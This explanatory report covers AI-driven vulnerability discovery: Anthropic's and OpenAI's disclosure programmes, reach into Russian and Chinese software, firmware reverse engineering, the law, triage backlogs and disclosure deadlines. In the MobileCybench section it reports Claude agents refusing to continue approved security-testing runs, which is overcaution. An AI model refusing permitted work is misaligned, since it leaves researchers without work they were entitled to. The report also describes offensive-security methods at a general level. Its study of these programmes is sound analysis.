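Anthropic also keeps a public ledger containing a hash for each finding, which is a string of characters calculated from the details. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can check that they match the hash. Anthropic withholds the project's name until the disclosure window closes.

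OpenAI chose a more labour-intensive approach. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) introduces a programme in which engineers from the security company Trail of Bits work with maintainers. They first agree with the maintainer on what would help. One project might want patches, another a better way to test its releases. The engineers then use OpenAI's models in several ways:

- They build fuzzing systems. One took less than a day to set up, and Trail of Bits estimates that doing it by hand would have taken at least several weeks.
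- They search for variants of known flaws, as Big Sleep did with SQLite, but start from the public record of past CVEs.
- They give the same input to several programs that should behave identically. If one responds differently, it may have a bug.
- They write tests from a project's published specification to see whether the software does what it promises.

A Trail of Bits engineer checks every security finding by hand before the maintainer sees it, reproducing the flaw, removing duplicates and correcting the severity. If the maintainer wants, the engineer also writes a patch. The maintainer decides which patches to use and how to disclose the flaw. By the launch in June, the engineers had worked on 19 projects, found hundreds of security issues and got dozens of patches accepted.

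| Programme | How it searches | Who or what checks a finding first | What it needs from the maintainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz | Runs test programs on altered inputs | ClusterFuzz | Build instructions, and test programs unless a volunteer writes them |
| Big Sleep, in open-source projects | An AI agent reads the code and tests its guesses | A person | Someone to read the report |
| Anthropic's programme | Claude models look for flaws | An outside security firm, except for findings sent directly | Someone to read the report |
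| Patch the Planet | Engineers combine AI with several kinds of testing | A Trail of Bits engineer | Agreement in advance, then decisions on patches and disclosure |

Patch the Planet also shares tools. Participating projects receive ChatGPT Pro and credits for using OpenAI's models in their own work. Some can also get Codex Security, OpenAI's tool for finding and fixing flaws.

### Russian and Chinese projects

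It is hard to tell how much rival-state code these programmes reach, because a project may begin in one country and later be controlled by another. Control matters more than origin, since whoever runs the project receives the report and decides how to respond.

The web server nginx is Russian software only by origin. The Russian programmer Igor Sysoev released it in 2004, but F5, an American company based in Seattle, bought the business in 2019 and closed its Moscow office in 2022. Anthropic's list of published findings includes a high-severity flaw in nginx, and reports about nginx go to an American vendor.

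Maxim Dounin, a Russian developer who had worked on nginx for years, started a separate version called freenginx in February 2024 because he objected to F5's handling of security, particularly its decision to issue CVEs for flaws in an experimental feature. freenginx is a volunteer project with no corporate owner, and OpenAI named it among the first participants in Patch the Planet. With its Russian founder, it is the closest to a rival-state vendor of any project on either company's public list, though it is not quite one.

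| Project | What it is | Where it began | Who runs it | On a public list from Anthropic or OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nginx | Web server | Russia, 2004 | F5 (United States) | Anthropic's |
| freenginx | Offshoot of nginx | Split from nginx in 2024 | Maxim Dounin and other developers | OpenAI's |
| 7-Zip | File compression program | Russia, 1999 | Igor Pavlov, its Russian author | Neither |
| openEuler | Operating system, mainly for servers | Huawei (China), 2019 | OpenAtom Foundation (China) | Neither |
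| OpenHarmony | Operating system for phones and other devices | Huawei (China), 2020 | OpenAtom Foundation (China) | Neither |
| Dubbo and RocketMQ | Tools that connect parts of large online services | Alibaba (China) | Apache Software Foundation (United States) | Neither |

7-Zip is the simplest case because its Russian author still runs it. Anthropic's list includes a flaw in the handling of 7z files, 7-Zip's format, but that flaw is in ClamAV, an antivirus program from the American company Cisco.

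Huawei gave openEuler and OpenHarmony to the OpenAtom Foundation, a Beijing organization that China's industry ministry supervises, so both projects remain in China. Alibaba gave Dubbo and RocketMQ to the Apache Software Foundation, an American non-profit with its own security team. A report about Dubbo can therefore go to that team first, though the people who then write the fix may well work for Alibaba.

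Neither company names a project that a Chinese organisation controls. The closest project on Anthropic's list is probably Gitea, a program for hosting source code. It grew out of a project that Chinese programmers started, but its maintainers now come from many countries.

This does not mean that Anthropic avoids Chinese projects, because its published CVEs and advisories name only about 50 of the 680 projects to which it has reported flaws, and openEuler could be among the rest. Nothing technical prevents Anthropic from scanning openEuler and writing to its security team, though Patch the Planet would need the foundation's cooperation.

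The programmes also reach Chinese and Russian software indirectly. openEuler is a version of Linux, and Anthropic has reported flaws in OpenSSL and in the Linux kernel, which is the core of the system. Alibaba's web server, Tengine, and Angie, which a Russian company develops, are both based on nginx. A fix in the original project can protect all of these if their makers notice it and copy it into their own versions. This indirect route probably covers far more rival-state code than any current scan of Chinese or Russian projects, but it doesn't protect code that Huawei or Alibaba wrote themselves.

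### An example: freenginx

OpenAI has not described its work on freenginx in detail, but its account of the programme describes the steps such a project would go through.

First, the engineers would ask the maintainers what they wanted. Given how freenginx began, the maintainers would probably have firm views on which bugs deserve a CVE. They would also have to decide whether to accept OpenAI's tools. OpenAI does not offer its services in Russia, so a maintainer living there might be able to receive the reports but not an OpenAI account.

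The engineers might then search for variants of old flaws. nginx has a public record of CVEs going back many years, and freenginx inherited most of its code. Suppose nginx's developers once fixed a function that used the length stated in a file without checking it. The system would extract that pattern, and an AI agent would search freenginx for other functions with the same flaw. If the agent found one, AI would run two more checks to rule out a false alarm and a third to see whether the finding was already on the list.

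Only a finding that passed all of these would go to an engineer at Trail of Bits, who would try to reproduce it on a working copy of freenginx. The engineer would also read the project's documentation, because some apparent flaws depend on settings the maintainers already tell people not to use. If the flaw was real, the engineer would judge its severity, prepare a patch if the maintainers wanted one, and send a private report through the project's usual security contact.

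Reporting a flaw in freenginx is more complicated than reporting one in a more isolated project, because other projects share its code. If the flaw was older than freenginx's 2024 split from nginx, nginx would probably have it too, and Tengine and Angie might. As soon as freenginx published its patch, an attacker could read it and try the same flaw on the others. The engineers would need to send private reports to F5 in Seattle, Alibaba in China and Angie's developers in Russia, and get them all to agree on a disclosure date.

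## Scanning closed-source products and firmware

An engineer checking freenginx can read every line of it. The maker of a home router usually keeps its source code secret and ships only the binary, so an outsider has to reverse-engineer it. It helps that the device is on sale, that older versions are often available for comparison, and that much of the software inside is open source. Many routers run Linux, whose licence obliges the maker to publish any changes it makes to Linux. The parts the maker wrote from scratch, such as the login page and settings menus, can stay secret.

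### From the box to a confirmed flaw

A researcher who wants to check such a router must first get its firmware. Many makers post updates on their support pages, but some of these pages later disappear. *FirmPilot* (Shen, Zhang and Xu, 2026) started with a public list of 10,913 firmware files for routers and similar devices, and 880 of the links no longer worked. If there is no download, the researcher can buy the router and copy the contents of its memory chip, but this is slow manual work that someone has to repeat for each model.

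Next, the researcher unpacks the file, which usually contains the core of an operating system and a compressed set of programs, settings and web pages. Unpacking tools recognise common formats by their characteristic bytes. They fail on unusual formats and on encrypted files, which look like random data. Shen and colleagues lost 1,675 of the remaining 10,033 files at about this stage.

The programs inside consist of machine instructions. A disassembler lists those instructions, and a decompiler turns them into something like the C code a programmer might have written. The result is readable but vague. Where the original code named a field, the decompiled version may show only its position. *Veritas* (Zheng, Jana and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "param_2 + 0x48", which means a place 72 bytes into some unnamed object. The reader can no longer see what the object is or how much room it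 has, and whether the code has a flaw often depends on that. Some companies publish symbols, which are files that restore the names of functions. Microsoft does so for Windows, but a router maker has little reason to.

Models depend heavily on decompilation. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2026) found them ineffective on Windows drivers until a decompiler had made the binary readable. But *VulDec* (2026) reports that automatic flaw detectors designed for source code tend to perform worse or fail on decompiled code.

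Reading the code only reveals possible flaws, so the researcher also needs to run it to confirm them. An ordinary computer can't run a router's programs directly, because they are built for a different processor and depend on the router's hardware. An emulator can imitate the processor, but the researcher still has to supply the settings the router would have stored, such as its region and network address. For one ASUS router, Shen and colleagues' system had to reconstruct 198 settings before the web server would respond.

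They tried this on all 10,033 files, allowing 40 minutes for each. An older tool with fixed rules got a response from the router's web server in 25 percent of cases. Success could mean as little as a login page, where testing begins. Their own system, which divides the work among several AI agents, succeeded on 52 percent of the files. Claude Code working alone succeeded on 5 percent, so a good general model isn't enough without tools made for the job. Their system succeeded on 70 percent of files from TP-Link, a company founded in China, but on only 13 percent from the German company AVM.

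Finally, the researcher has to make the suspected failure happen, and for some flaws an emulator isn't enough. An agent used by Bajaj and colleagues reported that a piece of firmware used blank encryption keys. When they let it plan its own checks, it recommended specific models of Bluetooth sniffer, a device that records radio traffic, for them to buy. The recorded traffic showed that the device being tested never ran the code with the blank keys.

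### Results without source code

Anthropic follows much the same steps with Mythos Preview. Anthropic says the model first writes plausible source code for a binary. Anthropic then gives the model both the source code and the binary, and asks it to find flaws and check them against the binary. This turned up flaws in closed-source browsers and operating systems, and firmware flaws that gave full control of smartphones. Anthropic published no counts or false-alarm rate for this work, and nobody had yet patched the flaws when it reported them.

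Four academic studies provide figures. In *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries*, Lee, Kim and Zhang (2026) looked for one family of timing flaws in 20 Windows components that low-privilege programs can call. Zheng and colleagues used binaries without symbols to look for programs that read or write past the end of a block of memory. *LLMs as Firmware Experts* (2025) describes a system that sends agents through the files of router firmware. In the most recent study, *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 12 programs from the core of Windows 11 with no hint of where to look.

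| Study | What the models examined | What they found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 20 Windows components, with symbols | All 64 known flawed functions | 2 to 4, depending on the model |
| Zheng and colleagues | Binaries without symbols | 90% of known flaws | None among 623 fully checked candidates |
| *LLMs as Firmware Experts* | Router firmware | 1,802 suspected flaws | 42 in a sample of 200 |
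| Kim and colleagues | 12 core Windows programs, with symbols | 248 findings, counted separately for each model | 58 of 334 reports failed checks |

The first two rows look better than they should. Lee and colleagues built their list of 64 flaws from those the competing agents had found and those other researchers had already reported, so flaws that everyone missed don't lower the score. They also used the best of three runs for each component. Zheng and colleagues' system handles only one type of flaw, and a separate program traces how an attacker's input reaches the dangerous operation before the model receives any code.

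In Lee and colleagues' study, finding flaws was much easier than proving them. Ordinary coding agents found 61 and 49 of the 64 functions, but could not produce a confirmed crash in any of 40 test cases because they had no way to start the Windows components properly or see what happened. When the researchers gave them tools to do both, the agents confirmed between 22 and 27. A scanning organisation would need to build such tools for every kind of product it covered.

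The firmware figures are probably closer to what an outsider scanning a cheap router would get. Reviewers checked 200 suspected flaws that the system had accepted and judged 142 real and 42 false, leaving 16 unaccounted for. They also checked 100 that it had rejected, and 26 of those were real. A flaw counted as real even if the attacker had to be on the network with a valid login, so many may not have been urgent. The system used DeepSeek-V3.1, a 2025 model, and current models would presumably do better.

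Kim and colleagues offer the best measure of what models miss. They tested seven models on a December 2025 version of Windows, in which Microsoft fixed 228 flaws over the next nine months. Together, the models found only 58 of those flaws. Across this and a second experiment with different tools, the models also found 146 flaws that still crashed the September 2026 version. An outside scan can therefore find many unfixed flaws even in a product that many people already examine, but a scan that finds nothing is weak evidence that the product is safe.

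Most of those 146 flaws let an attacker crash the machine or read data from its memory. About one in seven could give an attacker control or higher privileges. The results are less encouraging for scanning routers, whose main danger comes from the network. The three programs that handle network traffic produced 21 of the 248 findings in the main experiment, while three programs that read disks produced 186.

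The choice of model also mattered far more than it did on CyberGym, where GLM-5.3 scored about the same as Mythos 5. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol found 116 flaws, Claude Opus 5 found 56 and GLM-5.3 found 13. GLM-5.3 looked at 113 of the 154 functions in which at least one model found a flaw, but it usually failed to notice the problem or prove it. This suggests that CyberGym overstates how close the best Chinese models are to American ones, which strengthens the case for sharing the American models. However, the comparison doesn't directly test what a vendor would gain, since a vendor has the source code. Kim and colleagues also ran GLM-5.3 inside OpenAI's coding tool, which may not suit it.

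Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle. Each finding cost $37 with GPT-6 Sol and $11 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a Chinese model, not counting the test machines or the people who set them up.

### How much source code helps

Only one of the studies, *MobileCybench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), compares the same software with and without source code. It gave five AI agents 13 Android apps. In half the trials the agents had only the app as a user would install it, with its code deliberately scrambled, and in the other half they also had the source code. Each agent had two hours to produce a working attack.

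Access to source code raised the agents' success rate from 28.8 to 32.8 percent. It had a larger effect on the number of distinct flaws they found, which was 17 with source and 12 without. They found seven of these flaws only with source and two only without it.

The gap between success rates with and without source code is probably larger for firmware than these tests found. All 13 apps are open source, so the models may have seen the code in training even when the researchers withheld it. Android apps are also easier to decompile than most firmware because they keep more of their original structure. Source code did not change the success rates of the two Claude agents, but they refused to continue in 25 and 42 percent of their runs, even though Anthropic had approved them for security work. Those refusals may have hidden some of the benefit of having source code.

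GPT-6 Sol found 37 percent fewer flaws when Kim and colleagues removed the Windows symbols, and 67 percent fewer when they removed the disassembler instead. These figures are rough, because they ran each test only once per program and the loss from missing symbols came entirely from programs that handle files and disks. Still, an outsider scanning a router would normally start without symbols, while the vendor would have both the symbols and the source code.

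Better models may widen the advantage a vendor has from holding the source code. The security company XBOW tested Mythos Preview on websites with known flaws. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Mythos for Offensive Security* that the model missed 42 percent fewer flaws than Opus 4.6 when neither had the source code, and 55 percent fewer when both did. If that holds for other software, a vendor would gain more than an outsider from access to the strongest model.

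Having the source code doesn't guarantee that a tool will find a flaw, however. Zheng and colleagues describe a program that reads a number from a file, reserves 8 bytes of memory for each of that many items, and then fills them in. If the number is large enough, multiplying it by 8 gives a result too big for the computer to store, and the count starts again from zero. With 2^61 items, the program reserves no memory but still starts writing. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, had the source but dismissed the flaw because the reserved space and the number of items came from the same figure. The researchers' own system found the flaw in the binary.

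### What an outsider can't reach

Outsiders have no binary to study for a cloud service, because its code runs on the vendor's machines. A researcher can reverse-engineer the WeChat app on a phone, but not the servers that store and forward the messages. Many cheap cameras also rely on a server run by their maker, and a flaw there could expose every camera that connects to it at once.

The only way to test such a service from outside is to send it unusual requests and see how it responds. Ziegler found that Mythos Preview did worse without access to the live site than without the source code, even though all the flaws in the test were visible in the code. XBOW sells live testing, so it has an interest in this result. But if the result is right, a scanner that can neither read a cloud service's code nor probe the service lacks both of its main sources of evidence.

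Encrypted firmware is less of a barrier. The device has to decrypt the software to run it, so the key is usually somewhere inside. Sometimes the researcher can find the key in an older, unencrypted update. Otherwise someone has to extract it from the hardware, which may take weeks for one device model and can raise its own legal problems.

Some Chinese and Russian products are never sold abroad. An outsider has no ordinary way to buy the software that runs a Chinese power station or a Russian tax office, and asking for a copy would look like espionage. Flaws in these products would mostly harm people in those countries. Outsiders couldn't scan the products, but the vendors could if they were given the AI tools.

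An outsider cannot scan code before its release, as Mozilla plans to do with its own changes. The outsider also has to unpack and decompile every new version. A few vendors, including Huawei, have let foreign reviewers read source code at supervised centres, which would remove some of these limits.

Secrecy gives users little protection once the vendor releases a patch. *CyberBinGym* (2026) tests whether agents can identify a flaw by comparing the old binary with the new one. In its 100 tasks based on real flaws, the best agent identified the flaw in 88 and built a working attack in 20.

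### Little-known products

In April 2026 the security writer Bruce Schneier and David Lie raised another doubt in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security. Language models do best on material that resembles their training data, such as popular open-source projects, the major browsers and Linux. The models should therefore do worst on industrial control systems, medical devices, regional banking software and older embedded systems. Many products from rival-state vendors are of these kinds, or at least have documentation that few people outside the vendor's country read.

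Bajaj and colleagues' experience partly supports this. Their agents did best on firmware when they first identified the open-source projects inside it, looked up known flaws in them, and checked whether the maker had fixed those flaws. Without this starting point and a way to test their guesses, the agents often reported flaws that weren't there. The models apparently had much more information about the libraries than about the maker's own code. This helps even with an obscure router, because so much of its code comes from well-known projects.

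The models found new flaws in Windows even though its source is secret, but this is weak evidence against Schneier and Lie. Windows is one of the most widely discussed programs in the world, so the result tells us little about how the models would do on a Russian factory controller. Kim and colleagues did check whether the models were remembering fixes from their training data. The models were about as likely to find a flaw that Microsoft fixed after the training data ended as one it fixed before, though the sample was too small to rule out a moderate effect. The check did not test whether general familiarity with Windows helped them.

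Ziegler reports that Mythos Preview reasoned well about unusual firmware, including rare combinations of processor and operating system, but gives no figures. Shen and colleagues' collection includes many little-known devices, but all of them run Linux. None of these studies measures how well models find flaws in industrial controllers, medical devices or banking systems, the systems Schneier and Lie were most worried about.

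Fewer people have examined little-known products, so easy flaws are more likely to remain in them. Shen and colleagues applied a standard set of router checks to the devices they had managed to run, and confirmed 163 cases where a login such as a default password worked, and 30 older flaws that were already public. Such checks don't require an advanced model. A scanner could perform much worse on an obscure camera than on Firefox and still find more flaws in the camera that need urgent repair.

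For the deeper flaws, Schneier and Lie's argument supports giving the tools to people who know the product. They propose wider access for academics and specialists such as control-systems engineers. Most specialists in a Chinese medical device or a Russian factory controller probably work for its vendor or customers, so outsiders scanning the product can't easily find flaws that require that expertise.

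### Permission from the vendor

The AI developer may decline to examine a closed product even when an outsider could do so. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* applies to open-source software, and to closed-source software only where Anthropic has "appropriate authorization to conduct security research", a phrase the policy does not define.

When Anthropic used Mythos Preview to examine closed-source products, it followed the vendor's bug bounty programme, a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws, and did all the analysis offline. This suggests that a Chinese router maker with a similar programme might be giving enough permission without signing an agreement with Anthropic, provided the programme's rules allow this kind of research. A maker with no such programme would probably have to invite Anthropic to examine its products.

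OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) is broader. It covers flaws in "open-source and commercial software" and does not require prior authorisation. However, its examples of research on outside products are audits of open-source code and checks on software that OpenAI uses itself. It also allows "other methods as appropriate", so it does not rule out scanning a Chinese router, but nothing in it suggests that OpenAI plans to do so.

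Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI generally does not take part in bug bounties, so it would usually lack the kind of permission Anthropic relied on. Its policy on reporting flaws can't give it a legal right to take a product apart.

Anthropic's condition applies to flaws that Anthropic discovers. Independent researchers approved to use a Claude model may therefore be able to look at products that Anthropic won't, as long as they stay within the law.

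Anthropic includes a suggested patch in its report when it has the source code and its tools produce one. The vendor of a closed-source product will normally receive only a description of the failure and a way to reproduce it, so its own engineers will have to find and fix the mistake.

### The law on reverse engineering

Reverse engineering means working out how a product functions by taking it apart. Most commercial software licences forbid it, and courts may enforce the ban. In *Bowers v. Baystate Technologies* (2003), a US appeals court upheld such a ban against a competitor that had copied a product's features. A large AI company's lawyers would have to consider the possibility of a lawsuit, even though a vendor might not sue someone who had privately reported a flaw.

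US copyright law is more permissive. Courts have accepted some copying during reverse engineering as fair use, as in *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), where the aim was to make compatible games. A separate rule, Section 1201 of the Copyright Act, generally prohibits bypassing encryption and other technical locks, but the Librarian of Congress grants an exemption for good-faith security research. The exemption comes up for renewal every three years, and the current version dates from October 2024.

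The exemption applies only to research on a lawfully acquired device, or on a computer whose owner has agreed. The researcher must work in a setting designed to avoid harm to the public and use the results mainly to improve security. Someone who buys a router and decrypts its firmware fits these conditions fairly well. An organisation that decrypts thousands of downloaded files without owning the devices is less certain to qualify. The exemption is not a defence against claims for breach of licence or against computer intrusion laws.

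Those intrusion laws are the main obstacle to testing cloud services. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits unauthorised access to computers. Since 2022, the Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research, but that doesn't prevent private lawsuits, and it doesn't apply in China, where criminal law also prohibits intrusion. Americans who probed a Chinese vendor's servers without its permission would be taking a serious risk.

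The EU's 2009 Software Directive allows a lawful user to observe, study and test a program while running it, even if the licence forbids this. Its protection for decompiling is narrower. A user may decompile a program without permission where this is necessary to make another program work with it, but the directive restricts passing on what the user learns. In *Top System v. Belgium* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a lawful buyer may also decompile a program to correct errors that affect its operation. A researcher who decompiles a router's software only to report flaws to its maker may not qualify under either rule.

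Chinese law is fairly permissive on paper. The Copyright Law, as amended in 2020, allows people to bypass technical locks to test a computer system's security or to reverse engineer a program for research. They may not give others the means to do so or infringe the owner's other rights. China's Supreme People's Court has said that taking apart a product obtained through public channels does not by itself violate trade secrets. The product's licence may still restrict reverse engineering, and the vendor doesn't have to welcome the work.

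The simplest solution to most of these problems is for a foreign scanner to get the vendor's written permission, which can waive the licence ban, allow testing of cloud services and satisfy Anthropic's policy. But asking for permission gives up outside scanning's main advantage over tool sharing, the ability to reach vendors who have not agreed to anything.

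## How findings are checked, reported and patched

Anthropic publishes a running count of what happens to the suspected flaws its models find in open-source software. The latest count is from November 2, 2026, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) still used it on November 30.

| Stage | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate findings | 37,966 | |
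| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 | 17% of candidates |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 | 94% of those reviewed |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 1,862 after outside review, 3,225 without it |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 71% of reports |
| Patched | 629 | 12% of reports |

### From candidate finding to patch

One of the patched flaws was in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that would let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website is genuine, so a fake bank site would look real to visitors.

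Before a confirmed flaw goes to the maintainer, the outside firm or Anthropic checks that nobody has already fixed it. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) counts a report as acknowledged once the maintainer sends any reply, and a flaw as patched when a fix appears after the report went out.

wolfSSL's developers fixed their flaw, which became CVE-2026-5194. That did not protect everyone. A router maker that builds wolfSSL into its firmware still has to put the corrected version into an update, and the router's owner has to install it. Willis (2025), writing for Google Project Zero, calls the wait for the router maker the "upstream patch gap". Anthropic's 629 patches are fixes in the original projects, so the number of protected devices could be much smaller than the figure suggests.

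The number of CVEs is an even rougher guide. Anthropic counts 230 CVEs and 503 advisories on GitHub, where many projects keep their code, for a total of 733 identifiers issued for its findings. Not all of these are public yet. One flaw can have both a CVE and an advisory, some flaws have an identifier but no patch, and some maintainers release a fix without publishing anything about it.

### The queue for triage

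The firms' review is still necessary, even though 94 percent of the findings they review turn out to be real. Someone had already reported some of these flaws, and maintainers are unlikely to fix others, for instance because an attacker cannot normally reach the code.

Reviewers also lower many severity ratings. By May 22 they had assessed 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. About 91 percent were real flaws, but only 62 percent deserved the rating. *Found fast, fixed slow*, a CyberScoop opinion piece, says such disagreement is common because a model lacks information about how people use a project and which attacks its maintainers worry about. The piece is written from the viewpoint of HackerOne, a company that runs flaw-reporting programmes. Maintainers who have time for only a few fixes need accurate ratings to choose which flaws to fix first.

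The people who run a project may define a security flaw more narrowly than the people who test it. Professional testers checked 97 serious findings from an early version of OSS Scanner, Anthropic's free service for open-source projects. Of these, 85 met Anthropic's standard for reporting, 11 were real but duplicated other findings or known issues, and one was wrong (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*). But *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026) reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, judged 34 of the scanner's reports and decided that 19 did not describe security flaws. curl is only one project, and some of the 19 may have been ordinary bugs worth fixing.

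This would be a bigger problem with a closed product. Someone reviewing a flaw in a Chinese router's firmware may be unable to tell whether the faulty function is ever switched on in the routers customers buy, but the manufacturer's engineers would know.

Review is also slow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports that 5,008 candidates had been reviewed by August 26, so the outside firms reviewed only about 1,370 more in the next ten weeks. Over roughly the same period, the models added almost 12,000 candidates to the 26,153 recorded in early September in Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). At their current pace of review, the firms would need about four years to clear the queue, even if the models found nothing new. In June, Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, a company that sells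 data on flaws, had estimated 2.4 years, counting reports sent with and without review.

The confirmation rate rose from 91 to 94 percent in those ten weeks. Better findings can explain at most part of the rise, because the number of confirmed flaws grew by 1,433, more than the number of new reviews. Anthropic must have reversed some earlier rejections or removed some findings from the count.

After a flaw is confirmed, there is often another delay before it is reported. Of 6,009 confirmed findings, only 1,862 had gone to maintainers after outside review. Some of the others were duplicates or already known, but Anthropic says it has also lacked the capacity to report many confirmed flaws.

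Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) gives the shortage of human reviewers as the reason for OSS Scanner, which sends its findings unchecked to maintainers, who then check them.

### How many reports lead to a patch

The four percentages in the table multiply to 1.4 percent, but this is not the chance that a candidate finding ends in a patch. Multiplying them counts the 83 percent of candidates still waiting for review as if they had been rejected. Most reports went out without outside review, so the reported flaws are not a subset of the confirmed ones. The 12 percent is already a share of all reports, answered or not, so multiplying it by the 71 percent counts the unanswered reports twice.

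Many of the reports are also too recent to judge. Anthropic had sent 1,596 by May 22, so at least two-thirds of the November total went out after that date.

The older reports give a better idea of the patch rate. Maintainers had patched 97 of the 1,596 by May 22. By November 2, every report in that group was more than five months old and past the usual 90-day window. Anthropic does not say how many of the 629 patches belong to the group, but maintainers had patched at most about 39 percent of it, and less if any of the patches came from later reports.

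That limit assumes the counting rules stayed the same, but in the November update Anthropic stopped counting reports that duplicated its other findings, along with some that it had withdrawn. VulnCheck found about 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings in Anthropic's public ledger, together 28 percent of the entries. If the May reports shrank by the same proportion, about 1,150 would remain, and the limit would rise to 55 percent. Anthropic also misses some patches that maintainers release without announcing them. But the limit also assumes that every patch fixed a flaw from the oldest reports, which is very unlikely, so the real rate after five months is probably well below half.

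Critics have used a lower figure of 217 flaws fixed by maintainers, which Poireault (2026) attributes to VulnCheck in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. VulnCheck counted the ledger entries marked as fixed, while Anthropic's dashboard shows 629 patches on the same date. The ledger may be out of date, and VulnCheck's comparison of the 217 fixes with all 37,966 candidates is harsh, since maintainers had never received most of them. Even by Anthropic's count, seven out of eight reports had not led to a patch.

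Anthropic reported in May that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but this greatly understates the time needed. Maintainers had by then patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them, and the programme was too new for the average to include slow fixes.

### Overloaded maintainers

By May, several maintainers had told Anthropic that they were severely short of time, and some had asked it to send reports more slowly. Anthropic now tries to agree on a pace with a project before sending it a large batch, so part of the gap between finding and reporting flaws is deliberate.

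Maintainers used to complain mainly about the quality of AI reports. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation told Pogorelec that those from about 18 months earlier were "appalling", but that Anthropic's were as good as reports from people and sometimes better. Better reports do not necessarily mean less work, because a true report requires a fix, a test and a new release, while a maintainer can simply close a false one.

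Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page acknowledges that many projects already have more reports than they can handle. It recommends the service to projects that can keep up with verified reports of serious flaws and want more. This is sensible, but it makes the scanner least suitable for the projects with the fewest people, which may well have the most unfixed flaws.

Companies with paid staff are under pressure too. In *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity reports hearing much the same complaints from companies' product security teams as from open-source projects. A maker of cheap cameras may have a smaller security team than OpenSSL does. But reply rates from open-source maintainers are weak evidence of how a Chinese or Russian company would respond.

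In June the Linux Foundation launched Akrites, which gives critical open-source projects a shared team for responding to reports of flaws and a single disclosure process. *Policy Pulse* (2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among its roughly 20 founding members. The team can remove duplicate reports and help write patches, but each project still has to decide whether to accept a change to its code.

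### Sending a patch with the report

One way to reduce this work is to send a fix with the report of the flaw. When Anthropic does so, it labels the patch with its origin and offers to help the maintainer turn it into a finished fix. OSS Scanner also lets maintainers say what kind of patches they would find useful.

Little evidence shows how much it helps to attach a proposed patch to a report. Anthropic's dashboard does not separate reports that came with a patch from those that did not. The patch rate is low, so proposed fixes have not removed the bottleneck, but the rate might have been lower without them. Patch the Planet has had dozens of patches accepted, but the maintainers had agreed to take part and human engineers had checked the work. Anthropic could get much better evidence by attaching patches to a random half of its reports and comparing the results.

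A proposed patch probably saves the most time when the mistake is simple, such as a missing check on the length of an input, because the maintainer can see at once what the patch does. If the flaw comes from the program's design, a patch may stop the one failure the model demonstrated and leave others like it. The maintainer then has to understand both the flaw and the patch, which might take longer than writing a fix from scratch.

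Arapov also found that when a report includes a working exploit, an engineer can confirm the flaw immediately. This can save time on checking even if the proposed patch is poor. An exploit would also help with closed products, where an outsider without the source code usually cannot write a patch. However, if the report leaked, it would give an attacker a working attack.

### How long vendors have before publication

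Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all report flaws privately first, but they differ a good deal in how long they wait before publishing.

| Finder | If there is no patch | If there is a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Google Project Zero and Big Sleep | Publishes after 90 days | Allows 30 days for users to install it |
| Anthropic, reports sent before 2027 | Publishes after 90 days | Waits about 45 days before giving full technical details |
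| Anthropic, reports sent from January 1, 2027 | Publishes after 30 days for high or critical flaws, 45 for others | Waits about 30 days before giving full technical details |
| OpenAI | No fixed deadline | No fixed deadline |

Under Google's "90+30" rule, if a vendor patches a flaw within 90 days, Google publishes the details 30 days after the patch. A patch on day 85, for example, leads to publication on day 115. If there is no patch by day 90, Google publishes the details then. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page still showed 90-day deadlines in November 2026. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, Google also announces that it has done so, naming the product but giving no technical details. Willis hopes that companies that use the product in their own products will then watch for the fix.

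Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) attributes the shorter deadlines to the growing chance that someone else will find the same flaw. A 90-day window made sense when a flaw was likely to stay secret for months, but Anthropic no longer thinks that is likely. The company says it has seen more flaws being rediscovered but gives no figures.

Other evidence supports this. Garrity found flaws that maintainers appeared to have patched before Anthropic reported them, and the security company AISLE had already supplied a fix for one OpenSSL flaw that Anthropic later reported. In Groß's experiments on V8, the flaws found by Google's AI agent and by its fuzzer overlapped by about 60 percent. The duplicates in Anthropic's ledger are weaker evidence, because they show only that Anthropic found the same flaw twice. This evidence all comes from popular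 open-source code. Fewer people examine the software in an obscure camera, so a flaw there could stay secret for longer.

Maintainers will have 30 days to deal with a serious flaw reported by Anthropic, two-thirds less time than before (Zorz, 2026, *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*). Anthropic may grant another 14 days to a vendor that is making progress. It also plans to negotiate longer periods where software is hard to update, as in critical infrastructure, or where the fix requires changing a technical standard. If attackers are already using the flaw, the target is seven days.

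The new deadline does not apply to AI findings that no person has reviewed, so it may cover fewer reports than it seems to. Pogorelec explains that OSS Scanner reports have no mandatory deadline, though one may begin if Anthropic later confirms the flaw.

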